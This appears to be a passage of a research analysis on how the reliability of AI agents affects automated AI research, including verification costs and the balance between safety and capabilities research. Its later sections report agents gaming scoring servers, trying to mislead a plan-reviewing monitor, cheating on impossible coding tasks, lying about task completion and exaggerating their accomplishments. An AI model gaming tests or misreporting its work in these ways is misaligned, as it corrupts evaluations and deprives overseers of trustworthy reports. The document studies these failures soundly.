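Extra projects can help if they repeat earlier ones. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to findings that several studies support. If there is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a true one, a hypothesis that at least three of ten studies support is about 90% likely to be true.

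In the 1,000-project example, the laboratory could repeat each of the 52 claims once, using the same 95% reliable agents. If errors in the repeats were independent of the original errors, about eight real findings and fewer than two false ones would survive. The repeats would increase the number of projects by about 5% and raise the share of claims that are real from 23% to 83%, but the laboratory would lose about a third of its real findings.

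But if half of the false findings came from mistakes the agents would repeat, only 27% of the surviving claims would be real. Moonesinghe and colleagues also assume that studies are independent and unbiased, and warn that genuine replication is rare.

### When checking is cheap and exact

If an exact check required no resources, the laboratory could discard all 40 false findings and keep the 12 real ones. It could then make up for unreliable agents by running more projects, since doubling the number of projects would double its discoveries.

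Most checks cost something. The table shows the cost per confirmed finding, as a multiple of the cost of running one project, assuming that checks are always right.

| Cost of checking one claim | Cost per finding, 95% per step | Cost per finding, 99% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 | 55 | 1.5 |
| 10 projects | 127 | 71 | 1.8 |
| 100 projects | 519 | 208 | 2.5 |

As checks become more expensive, the ratio approaches 2.8. Cheaper agents could therefore make reliability more important, because an hour of a researcher's time would cost as much as a larger number of agent projects.

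The NanoGPT speedrun has an unusually good way to check results. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, so others can test a claimed improvement by running the code. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast, though two of the most active contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that did not work. These failures were unlikely to mislead anyone for long.

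METR also gave six AI models the task, starting from a highly optimised version, and let each spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. An exact score lets a laboratory benefit from many attempts, but only if some of them are good.

Exact checks also cover less than they seem to. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem matches the paper's claim. A score on data held out from the agent's training can expose a method that only memorised its examples. The score is worthless if the agent can find the answers, and it becomes less trustworthy if the laboratory uses the same data to choose among 1,000 projects, because some will do well by luck.

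### How economic models count researchers

Economic models of automated research mostly focus on how much progress speeds up as the number of AI researchers grows. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time. Two teams that write the same paper produce no more knowledge than one team would.

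Trammell, of the research organisation Epoch AI, proposes that research depends on either the supply of researchers and equipment or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining their work ("parallelization technology"), whichever is scarcer. This applies the strict weakest-link rule to a whole research effort instead of the steps of a project. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to test some changes before they could design the next ones.

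If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, progress accelerates as in the usual models. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology in general, progress accelerates less quickly. If it improves more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The article has no term for reliability. It comes closest to the subject when it discusses how similar copies of a model are. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Shared biases would also make copies worse at noticing each other's mistakes. His claim that repeated work is mostly worthless holds only if the first result was right. When only 23% of claimed findings are real, repeating them may be one of the best uses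 of extra agents.

Even without a strict limit, extra researchers may bring diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the number of effective researchers to the power of three quarters, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68%. If distinct results grew with the number of projects in the same way, but duplication did not reduce reliability, a laboratory with 95% reliable agents would need 73% more projects to match the better agents, rather than 51% more.

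Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could speed up its own development without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure the effective number of AI researchers as:

N = K × C^γ

K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability, and γ measures how much their capability is worth compared with their number. Estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3 on the scale used for C. At those values, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, is worth about 16% to 35% more AI researchers.

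This formula also has no term for reliability or false findings. It treats a better model as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones, which contradicts the fifth premise. In the 1,000-project example, extra computing power increases real and false findings by the same factor, while a more reliable model changes the ratio between them. A single number for effective researchers cannot represent both effects. The paper does discuss the effort verification takes in its text, and predicts that AI will help more with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, than with designing new architectures.

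Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the index had risen roughly 16 points. That comes to about 9% per point, and the researchers think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. In a July note for METR, two of the researchers called the paper's calibration very loose.

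Unreliable work would lower the 9% further. If output quadrupled but the share of sound work fell from 90% to 60%, sound output would rise only 2.7 times, or about 6% per point. The paper also cites a roughly eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day, but this does not measure how many of those lines are correct.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise compares more efficient AI to population growth, because it lets the same computers run more researchers. But a larger population may have fewer discoveries left to make. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents that improve algorithms to robots picking apples, and note that many observers think AI is getting only the low-hanging fruit. If the second 1,000 projects in the example had half as many discoveries to find, they would produce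 six real findings but still 40 false ones, so only 13% of their claims would be real.

### Whether people can keep up with the output

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automated research will produce far more than people can review. He estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time researchers could read about 100 million words a day, one ten-thousandth as much. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing power, which doubles about every seven months, their output by 2030 would be about a million times what those researchers could read.

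The assumed speed comes from an Nvidia report about one model on Nvidia's latest hardware, so other agents may be much slower. More importantly, most tokens are intermediate reasoning that people don't need to read to check a finding, so the number of claims is a better measure of the checking work than the number of tokens.

At six days per project, as in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 10,000 agents would finish about 11,700 projects a week. With 95% reliable steps and the same assumptions as in the 1,000-project example, about 610 of these would claim a major finding. Lermen's 1,000 researchers could spend more than one and a half researcher-weeks on each claim, so they could probably keep up at first. They would have no time for the other 11,000 or so projects, some of which might contain important mistakes.

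Researchers could not keep up with checking claims for long if the number of agents doubled every seven months. If each claim took a researcher a week to check, there would be more claims than researchers could check after about five months, or after about 11 months if each step were 99% reliable. More reliable agents would therefore delay the problem by only about six months, whereas quick, exact checks could prevent it in the fields that have them.

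No published data seem to show how many automated findings people can check in a week, but the use of AI in research is growing quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Some of that money may pay for checking, and the chart does not show how many findings resulted from the spending.

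A laboratory might not notice that its checking had fallen behind. *Above a Swamp*, an economic model of scientists' incentives, assumes that checking other people's work takes effort, as producing new findings does. Some low-quality research survives in every equilibrium of the basic model, and a field where nobody detects any may be one where nobody is checking. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process after its first few outputs prove correct. More reliable agents could make this worse, since reviewers would find fewer mistakes and might become less alert. A laboratory could test its reviewers by giving them some projects with known errors and counting how many of those errors they catch.

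## Whether safety research or capabilities research gains more from reliability

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by finding a better training method. Safety research aims to stop them from causing harm, and much of it is alignment research, which is meant to make them pursue the goals people intend. The same AI agents can do both kinds of research. If those agents became more reliable and honest, both fields would produce more sound results, but the balance between them might not change.

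Suppose a laboratory runs 300 capabilities projects and 100 safety projects, all with ten steps, and errors spoil both kinds equally often. With 95% reliable steps, about 180 capabilities projects and 60 safety projects are sound. With 99% reliable steps, the numbers rise to about 271 and 90, but the ratio is still three to one, so safety research has not caught up. It might even have lost time because, as Chan and colleagues point out, institutions already take years to respond to a new technology and may not speed up just because research does.

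### What can change the ratio

The ratio changes if safety and capabilities research differ in project length, how often someone catches an error, or how much harm an error does when people believe it.

Without checks, raising reliability from 95% to 99% per step increases the number of sound projects by 51% if they have ten steps and by 128% if they have 20. No published study seems to compare the size of this gain in safety and capabilities research. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, has to combine many pieces of evidence, but planning a large training run also takes many steps.

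To isolate the effect of checks, suppose all projects have ten steps and agents in both fields have the same raw error rate, the share of attempts at a step that are wrong before checking. By the earlier formula for checked steps, cutting this rate from 5% to 1% produces 9% more sound projects in a field where checks catch 80% of errors, but 39% more in a field where they catch only 20%.

The poorly checked field produces 74 sound projects for every 100 in the well-checked field at the higher error rate, and 94 at the lower rate. Longer projects could cancel the poorly checked field's larger gain, since the well-checked field would also gain about 40% if its projects had 40 steps.

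The difference between the fields is larger if believed errors do harm. If a spoiled project does as much harm as a sound one does good, lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% raises net value by 20% in the well-checked field and by 161% in the poorly checked one. If a spoiled project in the poorly checked field does twice as much harm as a sound one does good, the field's work has slightly negative net value at a 5% error rate. At 1%, its average project is worth 77% as much as a sound one.

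If capabilities research turned out to be harder to check than safety research, the same arithmetic would mean that more reliable agents shift the balance towards capabilities. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI raises productivity more in safety teams than in other teams, or on how often its errors escape human review. They suggest that companies compare the fields using staff surveys, tests of AI on both kinds of research, and randomised trials.

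### The case that safety work is harder to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a change improved a measurement, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they judge whether an experiment was informative and whether an interpretation fits the data, and they can usually test their judgement with another experiment. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it.

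Capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up work and some normal science. Safety research includes both, along with conceptual work such as identifying threats that nobody can test yet and deciding whether varied evidence makes a convincing safety case. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy and politics are so persistent.

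He is more optimistic about empirical alignment research. Researchers can look inside a model and repeat experiments at the speed of a computer, which biologists and neuroscientists cannot do with their subjects. He also expects that companies will want to automate sciences such as biology, and that their methods for evaluating that work would help with alignment too, though these methods may arrive too late.

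Carlsmith also expects evaluation mistakes to do more harm in safety research. A company can try again after a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if a flawed safety case leads it to release a dangerous system.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch than people's. If developers train agents on human approval, training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.

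The paper also describes a problem that more reliable steps would not fix. Suppose ten studies each find evidence that a model is safe, and each is correct within its stated uncertainty. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, a hundred more such studies would not reduce that risk. Better agents could run every experiment perfectly, and the safety case would still be overconfident if its writers treated the studies as independent.

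Safety research may also become harder to check over time. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes that people can check current models' transcripts for problems, but could not reliably do so for a system smarter than they are. Checks would then catch fewer errors, so fewer projects would be sound even if the agents were just as reliable.

Checks in capabilities research are imperfect too. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies discussed what would happen if AI fully automated their work. They said large experiments lose little time to bugs because researchers usually try them at a small scale first. But one thought that avoiding subtler mistakes, such as running an experiment to answer a misguided question, would be a significant gain. Small experiments can also lead researchers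 to wrongly reject methods that work only at a large scale.

Even tests with clear answers do not guarantee honest work. Researchers at the AI Security Institute cite developer-reported figures in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about completing such tasks 29% of the time.

### A safety problem with a score

Some safety research aims to improve a measurable score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

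On the main task, the models judged which of two chat responses was better. The strong model learned from the weak model's judgements, many of which were wrong. Its score, the "performance gap recovered", is 0 if it does no better than the weak model and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings on a forum. The agents scored 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

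The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, so they were in effect using the test data to choose their methods. Performance on new data is a better test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

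The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it made no significant difference. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. According to both accounts, the trial may have been at fault, because the researchers tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements.

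The agents also gamed the scoring. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest, or worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they changed the environment to prevent them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

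A score therefore quickly exposes a method that does nothing, but it rewards one that exploits a flaw in the test. The researchers still had to read the agents' work to catch such exploits. They found this manageable and say that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with ideas themselves would have.

### Ten more problems with scores

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten faults in AI models, including deceiving users, flattering them and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train it out of a small model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and an attempt did not count if it significantly damaged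 the model's general abilities.

The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks. As under the O-ring rule, a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it failed to improve.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most improvements appeared in longer simulated conversations too, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

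For comparison, 28 people with experience in safety research proposed methods for seven of the faults, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap, while six human proposals averaged 20%. That compares the agents' best methods with an average human proposal, and Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

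The people also could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring rule would have especially penalized untested ideas, since an idea scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark. For three of the seven faults, no human proposal scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison of people with agents. They suggest that people could choose the benchmarks, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine those methods.

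The study is therefore better evidence about the value of many attempts than about the value of reliable agents. If a score can pick out the best of 150 attempts, most of the others can fail with little harm. More reliable agents would reach a good method sooner, but this kind of safety research depends less on reliability than a long project with no score does.

A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, or tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 was the best method for any fault. But the agents also used Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed some of the same things they did.

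In a separate trial, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. Both figures cover only the ten faults in the study, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

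*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also reports an agent that reduces measured safety failures such as flattery and political bias. None of these studies includes capabilities research, so they cannot show which field has better checks, but they do show that not all safety research is hard to check. If checks caught 80% of errors in half of safety projects and 20% in the other half, the lower error rate would increase the number of sound safety projects by about 22%, instead of 39%.

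Chen and colleagues titled their blog post *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but their paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Other faults may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each attempt at a fix slow. The researchers therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

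### Which field would benefit first

Some people expect work on honest and reliable agents to help safety research most. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems often exaggerate what they have done and play down problems, mostly on difficult tasks that a program cannot easily check. If safety research has more of these tasks than capabilities research, it gains more from agents that report their mistakes.

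Honesty can help even if agents make as many mistakes as before. If agents admitted half of the errors that checks would otherwise miss, then at a 5% raw error rate the number of sound projects would rise by about 5% in the well-checked field and by 23% in the less-checked one. But agents can admit only the errors they know about, such as an invented number, and not a bug they never noticed.

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* supports work on reliability for a related reason. It suggests that the main danger from AI may plausibly be "slop", meaning careless work that looks convincing, rather than deliberate sabotage. If so, capabilities and safety researchers want much the same improvement in reliability. More reliable agents might also stop a company from trusting a false solution to the alignment problem, but they would speed up capabilities research, leaving less time to find a true solution.

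The opposing view is that capabilities research would gain as much, or gain sooner, because developers can train reliability most easily where they can score the results. The comparison of the two fields assumed that the raw error rate fell from 5% to 1% in both. If it fell only in the well-checked field, the other field would produce 68 sound projects for every 100 in the well-checked one, down from 74.

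This reverses the earlier result, but only if less than a quarter of the four-point improvement carries over to the poorly checked field. A quarter would lower that field's raw error rate from 5% to 4% and give it the same 9% gain, and anything more would give it the larger gain. The improvement could take years to carry over, however, and capabilities research would be ahead in the meantime.

Training could also make the remaining errors harder to detect, as the AI Security Institute's researchers fear. If the raw error rate in the poorly checked field fell from 5% to 4%, but checks went from catching 20% of errors to catching none, the share of sound projects would stay at about 66%. The developer might think the agents had improved a great deal, because reviewers would no longer find any mistakes.

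Limited computing power is another reason capabilities research benefits from reliable agents. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected the time needed to run experiments to be the main limit on progress, even with abundant AI labour. A laboratory with that constraint cannot make up for spoiled experiments by repeating them. Carlsmith notes that empirical alignment experiments often need much less computing power, so safety researchers may be able to repeat spoiled ones more easily.

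A laboratory that wanted to help safety research in particular could improve the checks instead of the agents. In the poorly checked field, with a 5% raw error rate, catching 80% of errors instead of 20% would increase the number of sound projects by 36%, almost as much as cutting the raw error rate to 1%. Carlsmith suggests that, to develop such checks, researchers could put deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people notice them. They could also ask physicists who do not know string theory to judge recent results in it with help from an AI system that has never seen the answers. Methods that passed these tests would also help capabilities researchers, especially with decisions that no benchmark can score.
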